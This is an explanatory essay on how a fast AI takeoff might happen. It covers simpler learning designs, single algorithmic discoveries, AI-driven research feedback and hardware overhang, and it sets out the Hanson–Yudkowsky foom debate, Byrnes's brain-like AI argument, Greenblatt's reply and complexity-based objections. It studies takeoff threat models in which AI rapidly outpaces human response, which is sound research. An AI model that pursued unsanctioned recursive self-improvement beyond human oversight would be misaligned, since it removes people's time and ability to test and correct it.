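# Routes to a fast AI takeoff: simpler designs, better algorithms and more hardware

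## What a fast takeoff is and what could cause one

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far above it. A fast takeoff would last days, weeks or months, while a slow one would last years or decades. The length matters mainly because people need time to respond. Governments would have more time to act, and engineers more time to test each system before building a stronger one, if the takeoff lasted decades rather than a week. Researchers disagree about whether a fast takeoff is likely and what would cause it. The proposed causes are a much simpler design for a thinking machine, a single discovery about algorithms, AI that rewrites AI software, a sudden move onto computers that already exist, and better or more numerous chips.

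### Takeoff, foom and intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known argument in 1965: a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The repeated step, in which an AI improves AI and the improved AI makes the next improvement, is now called recursive self-improvement. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, uses that term broadly enough to include a company where people still do almost all the work and a loop whose gains soon fade. An intelligence explosion is the stronger case, in which the feedback makes AI progress accelerate sharply.

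"Foom" is an informal word for a fast takeoff confined to one system or project. It became familiar through a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson. The debate began in 2008 and was published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in 2013. In Yudkowsky's definition, quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an AI becomes "way the hell smarter than anything else around" in "weeks or hours".

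Foom, or a sudden takeoff, and recursive self-improvement often appear together, but either could happen without the other. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, says that a sudden takeoff does not require self-improvement. It adds that Yudkowsky now thinks people may make large enough leaps by improving AI in ordinary ways before self-improvement does so. Self-improvement could also be gradual, at least at first.

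Writers define "fast" differently. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes to days, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*. His moderate takeoff lasts months or years, and his slow one lasts decades or centuries. A six-week takeoff would usually be called fast, but it falls between Bostrom's fast and moderate categories.

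### Speed, discontinuity and locality

People use "fast" for three separate properties of a takeoff, which causes much of the confusion in this debate. Speed is how long the takeoff lasts. Discontinuity is whether progress breaks from the earlier trend. Locality is whether one project gets far ahead of the others or many advance together.

Researchers also measure the speed of a takeoff in different ways. Bostrom used clock time. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue by Barnett, records the objection that the amount of work needed to make the systems safe would be a better measure, though harder to determine. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used the world economy: in a slow takeoff, output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. This definition of "slow" still permits growth far beyond anything in economic history.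 The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects to the word because it has come to mean "smooth", and a smooth takeoff might well take less calendar time than an abrupt one.

Barnett measures a discontinuity using a method from the forecaster Katja Grace, which counts the years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. If a test score had been doubling every year and one new system multiplied it by eight, that would be a three-year discontinuity. The measure depends on which past trend the forecaster extrapolates. Someone projecting the growth of the 1700s into the 1800s would have missed the industrial revolution. A curve can also steepen smoothly until it is nearly vertical, so a takeoff can be fast without a discontinuity.

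Hanson's position shows why locality needs separate treatment. He thinks machine intelligence could make the economy double within months, which is extremely quick, but he expects the growth to spread across many projects and firms. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of an attempt by Martin and Eth and others to map the arguments about AI risk, sets the main positions side by side:

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
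|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Jump without self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth afterwards | Ever-shorter doublings, with no significant intermediate ones | Ever-shorter doublings, passing through some of about a year | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
| Many comparably powerful systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

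Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion but disagree about nearly everything else related to it. The properties of a takeoff influence one another. Martin and Eth expect a discontinuity to favour a single leader, because one project will presumably reach it first. High fixed costs also favour a single leader by keeping competitors out, while easy trade in code and learned skills would spread the gains.

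### Training, running and effective compute

Most of the proposed causes involve computing power, which AI systems need for both training and running. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which contain adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network predicts a large body of text piece by piece, and after each error a procedure adjusts the parameters to make the error smaller. Running the model means using the finished parameters to produce output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

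As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, and running it takes about two. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of chips that performs 10¹⁸ useful operations a second would finish in about 69 days. The same cluster could then run the model. Each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations, so at the same rate the cluster would produce five million tokens a second, enough for 100,000 copies working at once at 50 tokens a second each.

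Now suppose programmers find a method that gives the same results with a quarter of the operations. The same chips now do what four such clusters did before. Effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it, has risen fourfold. If the owner also triples the number of chips, it rises twelvefold, a little over one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). Forethought uses the same product in its equation for AI labour, L = C × A, where C is the compute devoted to improving AI and A is the AI's computational efficiency. Real improvements are less uniform, since a method that reduces the compute needed to train an AI may do little to reduce the compute needed to run it.

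Effective compute also can't measure every improvement in software. It expresses better software as the amount of hardware the old software would need to match it, and no such amount exists for a task the old software could not do with any amount of hardware. Forethought makes a related point about its own equation. If A measures efficiency, the model describes a "labour explosion" and leaves out any rise in the intelligence of each worker. Forethought treats the result as something of a lower bound, because an AI able to improve its efficiency could also work on its intelligence.

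### How earlier writers sorted the causes

Some of the AI-risk literature of the 2010s divides the routes to a fast takeoff into a hardware overhang, an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion. In a hardware overhang, the first human-level AI needs far less computing power than the world already has, so its owners can immediately run many copies of it. In an intelligence explosion, AI repeatedly redesigns itself to be more intelligent. In a speed explosion, AI repeatedly makes itself faster without improving the quality of its thinking. Suppose AIs doing this research need two years to double their own speed. The next doubling takes them one year and the one after that six months, and the infinite series adds up to four years. That sum assumes that every step of the work speeds up with the thinking, including building any new machines.

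In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter noted that if everything in a society of minds sped up uniformly, the minds inside it might notice nothing. He asked whether an explosion has really happened if nobody experiences it as one. People outside the society, still running at the old speed, would clearly face a practical problem.

Bostrom put the matter into a formula. The rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance:

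dI/dt = O / R

Optimisation power (O) is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance (R) is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. People supply the effort at first, but after a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it.

What happens then depends heavily on R. In a simple model, human-level intelligence is 1, time is measured in years, and the system supplies all its own optimisation power, so O = I. If recalcitrance stays at 1, intelligence grows exponentially and takes about 4.6 years to climb from 10 to 1,000. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the same climb takes 990 years. If it falls as intelligence rises (R = 1/I), the climb takes 36 days. The figures are arbitrary because intelligence has no agreed unit, but the dispute is mainly about which case is closest to the truth. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion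 Microeconomics* (2013), called the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more a mind improves when it puts its gains back into improving itself.

Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well be low. One last insight could complete a nearly finished algorithm, a machine that could read quickly could absorb the whole internet, and a project could buy more hardware. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. The formula itself doesn't support that conclusion, since it is true by definition, and *Superintelligence 6* is sceptical of the rest of his argument. A commenter in its discussion asks why an AI would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Language models support the commenter's point, because their developers trained them on much of the web's text from early on. Most of the jump that reading could have produced has instead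 been part of the gradual progress of the past decade.

The guide also doubts that the crossover is near. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its work time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Such feedback hardly matters unless a project supplies a large share of its own inputs, which AI that does research is far more likely to do than a search engine. More effort may not bring proportionally faster progress either. The guide compared public funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980, with measures of the technology's progress and found surprisingly little relationship, though the comparison was rough and covered only one technology.

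Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence that a takeoff might produce, which *Superintelligence 5*, the guide to his previous chapter, describes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. How much extra hardware helps depends on the form. Someone who thinks and acts ten times as fast finds a fact online in a tenth of the time, whereas ten ordinary people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one would. The 100,000 copies in the example above would be a collective superintelligence at best, strong on work that divides into independent parts. Bostrom thought each form could eventually build the others.

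Martin and Eth make the most important distinction between causes of a fast takeoff. They treat an explosion driven by feedback and a jump without self-improvement as independent possibilities, so both, either or neither could happen. They give three conditions for an explosion through software: further improvements must not become steeply harder, there must be no ceiling just above the human level, and progress must depend more on intelligence than on physical processes that can't be sped up. They also allow for an explosion through hardware, in which AI systems design better hardware that runs more AI systems, and their population explodes even if no single system becomes more intelligent.

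A jump could happen without any of this. It could carry AI up to the human level if so few breakthroughs remain that the last one covers a large part of the distance, or if the last piece is a "missing gear" without which the rest does not work. Martin and Eth give the example of whole brain emulation, where 99% of the work would presumably yield far less than 99% of the ability. A jump could also start at the human level, if the first system to reach it overshoots or if spare hardware is already available to run it. The weak point is the count of breakthroughs, because Martin and Eth assume that all breakthroughs are of comparable size and admit that they have not settled what a fundamental breakthrough is.

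### Four quantities that could change suddenly

These schemes still group together causes with different bottlenecks. A speed explosion could come from faster chips, more efficient software or more machines, and someone trying to foresee or prevent it would have to watch something different in each case. Asking which quantity changes suddenly helps to separate these causes.

| Quantity | What happens | Does it need feedback? |
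|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the design | A short, general design turns out to be enough for general intelligence | No |
| Efficiency of algorithms, by one discovery | The same chips do far more after a single new idea | No |
| Efficiency of algorithms, by AI research | AI improves AI software, and the better AI continues the work | Yes |
| Amount of hardware in use | An existing model moves onto many more existing machines | No |
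| Quality and number of chips | Chips become much better or factories make many more of them | Yes, for the change to be sudden |

Design complexity here means the complexity of a learning system's architecture (its general plan), as opposed to its content (the knowledge and skill it has acquired). If people had to specify much less before a system could learn everything else, a small group with modest computers might build what had seemed to require an industry. This route is sometimes called "simplicity-foom". The idea comes from Yudkowsky's arguments, but the origin of the name is unclear, and there is no good evidence that he coined it. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a similar scenario that it says was common a decade or two ago. In it, a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or maybe months.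 The system gets there by recursive self-improvement, so the scenario combines two causes that could operate separately. A simple design explains how so few people with so little hardware could succeed, and the feedback explains the speed. In the strict sense, simplicity-foom emphasizes the simple design.

Algorithms take up two rows because the same gain in efficiency can happen in two ways. A person might have one idea that cuts the cost of the example model to a hundredth, or a succession of AI researchers might reach the same figure through many small savings, each making the next a little easier to find. The single idea brings only one large gain, while the small savings can continue as long as the remaining improvements don't become harder to find faster than the researchers improve.

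Using more hardware requires no new knowledge. If the owner of the example model gained access to nine more clusters of the same size, it could run a million copies instead of 100,000 once the parameters were loaded. The increase ends when the available machines run out. Making new chips is slower, because designing them, equipping factories and manufacturing them ordinarily takes years. A sudden change would need AI to speed up all of these steps, which is why Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, count chip technology and chip production as feedback loops alongside software.

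One route can also set off another. A discovery that cut the computing power needed to run each copy of the example model by three quarters would let the same cluster run 400,000 copies instead of 100,000. If those copies were good enough to do AI research, they would supply the workforce for a feedback loop of AI improving AI, even though the original discovery didn't depend on one.

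## A much simpler design: Yudkowsky's argument and its modern form

A simplicity-foom would start in a world where capable AI is expensive. Developers reach each new level of ability by adding computation, data and engineering, so only large organisations can build the best systems. Then a researcher, or an AI doing research, finds a compact design that can learn as much from a far smaller start. Ability now rises while the complexity and cost of the system fall. The rise can be quick because the finder doesn't have to build data centres or hire thousands of engineers before making the next version.

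The speed depends on how much less computation the new design needs. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, by the figure Byrnes uses. The example cluster from the previous section would take about 230 days to perform that many. If a new design reached the same level with a thousandth of the computation, the cluster would finish in less than six hours, and a laboratory with a hundredth of the cluster's computing power would finish in a little over three weeks.

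A design simple enough to describe in a few pages can still need an enormous amount of computation to learn anything. A fast takeoff by this route requires a design that is simple and also needs little computation, and much of the evidence bears on only one of these properties.

### Architecture and content in the 2008 debate

Yudkowsky argued for the power of architecture mainly from the gap between people and chimpanzees. In his debate with Hanson, he wrote that people credit their achievements to knowledge and to methods such as science because they can see both, but can't see the algorithms of their own brains. A person knows what she is looking at, for example, without knowing how her visual cortex works it out. To see what different algorithms would do, one has to look at another species. A chimpanzee's brain has much the same large-scale structure as a human one, though the human brain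 is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our body size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. Yudkowsky thought these differences were tiny compared with the difference in what the two species can build.

Yudkowsky inferred that natural selection had met no diminishing returns in its search for better brains, at least up to the human level. A designer might do much better than selection, which only tries small changes to what it already has. Designers can have insights, by which he meant knowledge that makes a wide range of problems much easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. He estimated that about ten insights were still missing, and thought that one or two might matter most. He also suspected that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996. He thought that evolution had not designed the brain very cleverly, and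 that the brain must use inefficient algorithms because its neurons fire at most about 100 times a second. He called his hardware estimate rough and said he had no real numbers to support it.

Hanson regarded the step from chimpanzees to people as a one-time gain. In his view, human brains changed enough to let people pass on knowledge, which then accumulated. If he was right, there is no second such jump to be had, and an AI would still need most of what people have learned since, whereas Yudkowsky's view implies that a better architecture could produce another jump. Comparing people with chimpanzees can't settle this, because chimpanzees lack both human circuitry and human culture.

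Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who saw in 1962 that people could use computer tools to make better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a lead of many years and much of the right general plan, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that a look at modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few important ones.

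In 2010 Hanson compared minds with cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised, yet nobody fears that a theorist will discover the deep mathematics of cities and use it to design one that outcompetes all the others. Cities work because people have got many interdependent details right, and Hanson thought that minds were the same and would improve gradually for the same reason. The analogy is incomplete because planners have to settle a city's details, whereas a learning system can pick up its own, so a mind with many intricate details can still have a simple design.

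### Eurisko and Cyc

Both men cited the career of the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. In the 1980s Lenat worked on Eurisko, a program that used heuristics (rules of thumb) and could change them, including the ones it used to make changes. Some of the changes helped, and the improved rules made a few further improvements before progress stopped. Yudkowsky admired Eurisko, but he thought it stalled because it was so much less capable than Lenat, and that the remedy was a better architecture.

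Lenat drew the opposite lesson. He decided that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, so programmers should enter knowledge by hand until a system knows enough to read and ask questions for itself. He spent the following decades on Cyc, a vast database of common-sense facts in logical form. Hanson found the reasoning plausible and said that anyone who admired Eurisko should take Lenat's conclusion seriously. If architecture mattered less than people supposed, a better architecture was also less likely to cause a foom.

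Yudkowsky thought Cyc hopeless and proposed a test in which every English name in a program is replaced with a random symbol, to see what the program can still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play exactly as before. Cyc would keep a little arithmetic and logic, he said, but the rest of its apparent knowledge came from the English words, which had meaning only for the programmers. Hanson answered that people would fail too, since nobody could hold a conversation after such a replacement. Yudkowsky then said that a trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "is-capital-of" and "France" in the right order, but the animal will not have learned anything about France.

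Cyc's later history favours Yudkowsky, because the leading AI systems don't use it. But those systems only partly support his view. A language model receives words as arbitrary numbers, much as in his test, and learns how they relate from a large share of everything people have written. Its developers needed a general learning architecture, which Cyc lacked, but they also needed an immense amount of human content. Lenat seems to have been wrong mainly in thinking that people would have to enter that content by hand.

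### AlphaGo Zero

The argument resumed in October 2017 over AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. The original AlphaGo had studied expert human games. It used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions, and both guided a search through possible continuations. AlphaGo Zero had a single network, which learned entirely by playing against itself. It passed the best human players after three days, ran on four of Google's specialised chips and was stronger than any earlier version.

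In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side. DeepMind had built a better player by discarding centuries of human Go knowledge, even though the need for such knowledge was supposed to be the obstacle to rapid progress. It also hadn't needed the market of specialised components on which Hanson expected AI developers to depend. Yudkowsky was most impressed by the speed. In about two years, computer Go had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than all of them, without any program redesigning itself. He admitted that he had not foreseen this and would have lost money betting against it. He concluded that people could produce something resembling foom merely by improving and simplifying an architecture.

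Hanson replied that computer science had long had simple tools with superhuman abilities. Computers sort lists better than anyone, and linear regression, which can be built from basic operations such as matrix inversion, makes superhuman predictions in many fields. In his view, AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool. Programs that do many kinds of work are still complicated combinations of tools, and managing that complexity is most of the difficulty. A general AI would have to do nearly everything that people do in an economy, so a simple program for one game is little evidence of how simple a general AI would be. He accepted that the opposite view was hard to refute. One last tool might make a few obvious combinations sufficient for almost all work, which would give its discoverers an enormous advantage.

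Go also suits this kind of learning unusually well. The rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and a computer can play millions of games and determine the winner of each. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a war game with hidden information, started by imitating human players. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* counts this slightly in Hanson's favour.

A reader discussing Hanson's reply named two findings that would support Yudkowsky: a confident scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and homogeneous, and a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson agreed that evidence of this sort would be the most relevant. Some evidence of the second kind arrived within a few years. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, noted that OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 fitted the same pattern as AlphaGo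 Zero, because a very simple standard architecture had beaten all sorts of specialised programs without extra training for their tasks. He also mentioned that this had taken "tons of compute".

### How the 2008 predictions turned out

Some fifteen years after the debate, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the debate's predictions by whose followers would have been more surprised by what had happened since.

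| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, programmed AI or computer copies of scanned brains? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AIs easily exchange what they have learned? | No | Yes, once architectures become standard | Hanson |
| Do one project's improvements help the others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
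| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Will AI need humanity's accumulated knowledge? | Not much of it | Yes | Unclear |
| How many insights are missing? | About ten, perhaps fewer | Many, most of them small | Unclear |

The total slightly favours Hanson. The row on computing power matters most for the simple-design route. The rise of modern neural networks began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program whose makers used graphics chips to train a far larger network than they otherwise could have. For the rest of that decade, the computation in large AI training runs doubled about every six months, and most of the improvements depended on that growth. This would have greatly surprised anyone who had believed that a 1996 desktop might have enough computing power.

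Yudkowsky's answer, quoted in the scoring, is that AI needed so much computation because researchers were not clever enough to do without it, and that a better-understood design would need far less. He may be right, but he could have given the same answer however much computation AI had turned out to need, so the record offers little support for it.

Some readers thought the scoring was too kind to Hanson. One argued that anyone who admired Cyc should have expected every skill to need its own engineering, and so should not have expected neural networks to work at all. Another imagined sending either today's chips or today's research papers back to 2008. He thought the papers would have done more, because researchers who knew the right algorithms could have made a lot of progress on the old machines and would have known what new ones to build. Other readers thought Hanson should also have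 won the row on human knowledge, since the most useful systems learn mainly by imitating what people have written.

The last row depends heavily on what counts as an insight. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 to many small improvements, which seems to fit Hanson's view. A reader objected that the main difference was more computation and the engineering needed to use it, and predicted that programmers would soon match GPT-4 with very simple code. Yudkowsky has since said that he argued in 2008 for simple architectures that work across many fields, because people design cars without a special part of the brain for it. The scorer searched the book for that argument but did not find it. In the book, Yudkowsky did say that human-level AI would be broad, but a broad system can still be complicated.

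Yudkowsky revised his view in September 2021, in an online chat published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. A participant doubted that systems like GPT would soon lead to rapid self-improvement. Yudkowsky replied that the truth had turned out to be even further from Hanson's view than the position he had defended in their debate. He had been unpleasantly surprised by "how little architectural complexity is required" for systems that generalise, and by how fast such systems improve with more computation. He could now imagine AI reaching the human level or somewhat beyond it by scaling alone, without the tricks he had once thought necessary. He also found it more plausible that AI would stay for a while at an interesting level short of superintelligence before any foom began.

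This keeps only one half of the simple-design argument, at least for existing systems. The transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all large language models, can be explained in a few pages, but the best models have become far more expensive with each generation. So far, ability has risen with a fairly simple design and a rapidly growing budget, while a simplicity-foom requires the budget to shrink.

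### Byrnes's "simple(ish) core"

Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in June 2025 that the design that needs little computation is still to come. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. Their developers compensate with scale (more computation) and "schlep" (long, tedious research and engineering). He expects that language models will never be able to carry out a large project entirely by themselves, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in annual revenue. People can do this, so some other algorithm must be able to as well.

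Byrnes's evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Researchers have proposed dozens of theories of what the layers do, but these conflict, and the simulations are only toy models. If one of the theories were correct and complete, a simulation of it could do what a cortex does, including inventing new sciences and running companies. Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered. For readers who doubt that the cortex is uniform, he also argues that the design of the whole brain has to fit into the genome. With that one design, unmodified, people went from the African savannah to farming, computers and rockets.

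The cortex shows that a general learner is possible, but not that the missing algorithm is very different from the known ones. Some readers of the essay suggested that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, building a large predictive model of the world, and that neuroscientists might fail to recognise a familiar algorithm in brain tissue. On that view, the parts that language models lack may lie elsewhere in the brain, and developers could add them to existing systems one at a time.

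Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to need almost no adaptation to new work. Economists tend to assume that people will have to do research before AI can handle, say, a particular kind of industrial design, while many AI researchers expect AI to do that research. Byrnes thinks nobody will have to do it, because the system will learn the job itself. A person operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot improves within a few hours, without anyone doing research first.

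Byrnes guesses that about one gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, would be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed and to train it from scratch. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation that language models took in 2022, or about 2 × 10²² operations if GPT-4 is the standard. A commenter on the essay estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations, perhaps as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime, would cost roughly $200,000. At that rate, Byrnes's training run would cost about $13,000. It might take many months on a single gaming chip, but he expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks.

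The essay itself gives little support for these numbers. Byrnes points to a 2020 comparison in which two kinds of neural network gained at different rates from extra computation. This shows that the return on computation depends on the algorithm, but not that some algorithm is a thousand times better. The estimate rests mostly on his opinions about what the brain computes, which he defends elsewhere. Memory is another difficulty, because the brain has something like 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times what a gaming GPU holds. Byrnes can be right only if a machine can manage with far fewer stored numbers than the brain has connections.

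### From unimpressive to superintelligent

Byrnes also estimates that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 more person-years of research, so he expects a team of ten to need three years at most. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, estimates that the same progress would take millions of person-years.

The estimate leaves out the work needed to reach the starting point, which Byrnes thinks will be hard. "Impressive" means something like helping with AI research or opening a large new market, in ways that language models can't already match. Until shortly before the method becomes impressive, it might look like probabilistic programming does today, a speciality that most people ignore but that has some enthusiasts and a few commercial uses.

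He expects so little work to remain because the two kinds of system learn differently. Language models imitate human writing, so they become useful early, but he thinks they will struggle to go far beyond existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work its way up without such imitation, as AlphaZero did (a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess), and any obstacle that could keep it from reaching superintelligence would probably have stopped it before it became impressive. For example, he says, children who grow up without any grammatical language around them can invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but a language model trained on data without grammar would not start producing it.

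Once such a system reached human level, its developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, copy it and merge what the copies had learned. They would also have about 100,000 neuroscience papers to consult if they got stuck. Byrnes thinks that once they understood the brain in outline, they could quickly make use of the details.

One reader questioned the limit Byrnes sees for language models. Developers no longer train the models by imitation alone. They also reward them for solutions that a computer can check, such as formal proofs. The reader thought this could teach the models to solve kinds of problem that no person can solve. Byrnes doesn't expect such training to take language models to superintelligence, but he doesn't argue the point in the essay.

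None of this requires recursive self-improvement. By Bostrom's formula, making a system a thousand times easier to improve has the same effect as putting a thousand times more effort into improving it. People who expect a fast takeoff from language models generally think that improvement is hard and getting harder, but that AI researchers will increase the effort faster than the difficulty grows. Byrnes expects improvement to be easy all the way from the first impressive result to superintelligence. If he is right, an ordinary research team could get there with ordinary effort.

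Byrnes expects AI to become good at AI research at some point along the way, but he thinks this would only shorten the end of an already short period. Yudkowsky put much more weight on AI's skill at improving AI. Byrnes disagrees because, in his view, an AI that can do excellent research must already have taken the more important step of gaining general competence that carries over to every other field.

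Byrnes puts the whole interval at between zero and two years. At the short end, an AI would become impressive and then superintelligent within one training run, perhaps in the same week. Two years would be too slow for a fast takeoff in the usual sense. The resulting AI could learn almost anything, though it would not know everything. If asked about cryptocurrency for the first time, it might spend a day reading and experimenting, and then know more than any human expert. Byrnes thinks this kind of AI is probably 5 to 25 years away, though he holds that estimate loosely.

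### Whether weaker versions would come first

Other researchers are also looking for something better than larger language models. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) reports on several who have a great deal of money for the search. Yann LeCun said before leaving Meta that scaling language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that the field has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". If researchers like these find a better design, they will probably try an early, inefficient version on a very large cluster long before anyone gets it to run on a gaming chip.

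In a long reply to Byrnes, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt mainly argued that before anyone has the complete design, people will have worse versions that make up for their faults with more computation. He expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Developers might also combine the early versions with language models, which would make the change more gradual. Byrnes had challenged people who expect a smooth takeoff to name the bottleneck that would slow it down. Greenblatt answered that the slow part would be improving efficiency, from an AI that needs a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts to one that is as efficient as the brain.

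He also denied that a simple core is quick to develop. He estimated that a 30-page guide could convey much of what makes modern language models work, but people needed many years of research to get from the basic idea to the current systems. The brain also looks more complex to him than a language model does.

Greenblatt also read the history of Go differently from Byrnes. Computers took many years to pass through the human range in both chess and Go. He estimated that for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, each tenfold increase in computation raised skill by two to four standard deviations, measured on the spread of human players. At that rate, going from a skilled player, two standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman one, 7.5 above, would take about 30 to 300 times more computation. For AI in general he expected slower progress around the level of the best humans, about 1.2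 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate held for the whole climb, it would take nearly 40,000 times more computation. A project that already filled the largest data centres could not quickly add that much computation, though one that began on a few chips could.

Byrnes answered that mixing in imitation would do more harm than good. When Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. If her brain made her repeat his words in similar situations instead, she would learn less. He compared language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which were decent players but were soon made irrelevant by AlphaGo's method. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison implies language models would first automate a substantial part of human work, and a new method would then overtake the best people over a year or two with vast computing resources. That is a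 rapid change, but very different from a small team surprising the world with a few chips.

Another commenter argued that the brain's algorithm must consist of many separate innovations that each helped on their own, because natural selection only keeps changes that are useful when they appear. If there were 20 such innovations, researchers who had found half might already have a general AI, though it might be extremely expensive to run or no better than an unskilled person. Finding the other half could take a long time.

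A third reader replied that copying a finished machine differs from evolving one. Engineers developed the steam engine through cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes granted that there could be weaker versions but expected that language models would already be better at anything they could do, so they would attract little attention until their makers had most of the pieces. The disagreement is therefore largely about how useful an incomplete version would be, and the brain offers little direct evidence on that because nobody has yet built an incomplete version of one.

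## Whether a simpler system can be a more capable one

A system can be simple in one respect and enormous in another. It can have short source code and few distinct parts for programmers to understand and fit together, but still need a lot of storage for its learned weights (a network's parameters after training) and a lot of computation to train and run. People who argue about simple designs often switch between these meanings of simplicity.

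The earlier 100-billion-parameter model shows how far these measures of simplicity can diverge. A programmer can write a bare training program for a transformer in a few hundred lines, and nearly all of the network is one kind of block repeated dozens of times. Yet the weights fill 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and training takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Cyc, by contrast, had a vast hand-written store of facts and no learned weights. For a simplicity-foom, the size of the weights matters less than the code, the parts and the computation, so long as the weights fit in the machine's memory.

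### Kolmogorov complexity and the case against self-improvement

Some critics think that mathematics prevents a program from writing a successor more capable than itself. They rely on Kolmogorov complexity, an exact measure of how short a description can be. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

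Here U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p is a program and |p| is its length in bits. A million zeros have a very low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. The standard reason, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, is that there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. Switching to another programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, whatever the string.

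*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes the objection from a Twitter user called Anton. He defined intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions from the available information, and assumed that a more intelligent program must have a higher complexity. Suppose program p₁ writes program p₂. Then the instruction "run p₁, then run whatever it prints", together with p₁, already does everything p₂ does. If c is the length of that instruction,

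K(p₂) ≤ K(p₁) + c

so the successor can't be more complex than its author by more than a small constant. If p₁ also reads some data d before writing, the limit rises to K(p₁) + K(d) + c.

Repeated rounds of self-improvement add little complexity to a program. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) reports a proof by Mahoney that the complexity of the nth program in a self-improving sequence grows no faster than the logarithm of n. The billionth version can be specified with just the original program and the number one billion, which takes 30 bits to write, so a billion rounds would add less than four bytes of complexity. The paper concludes that self-improving software could gain very little knowledge in practice.

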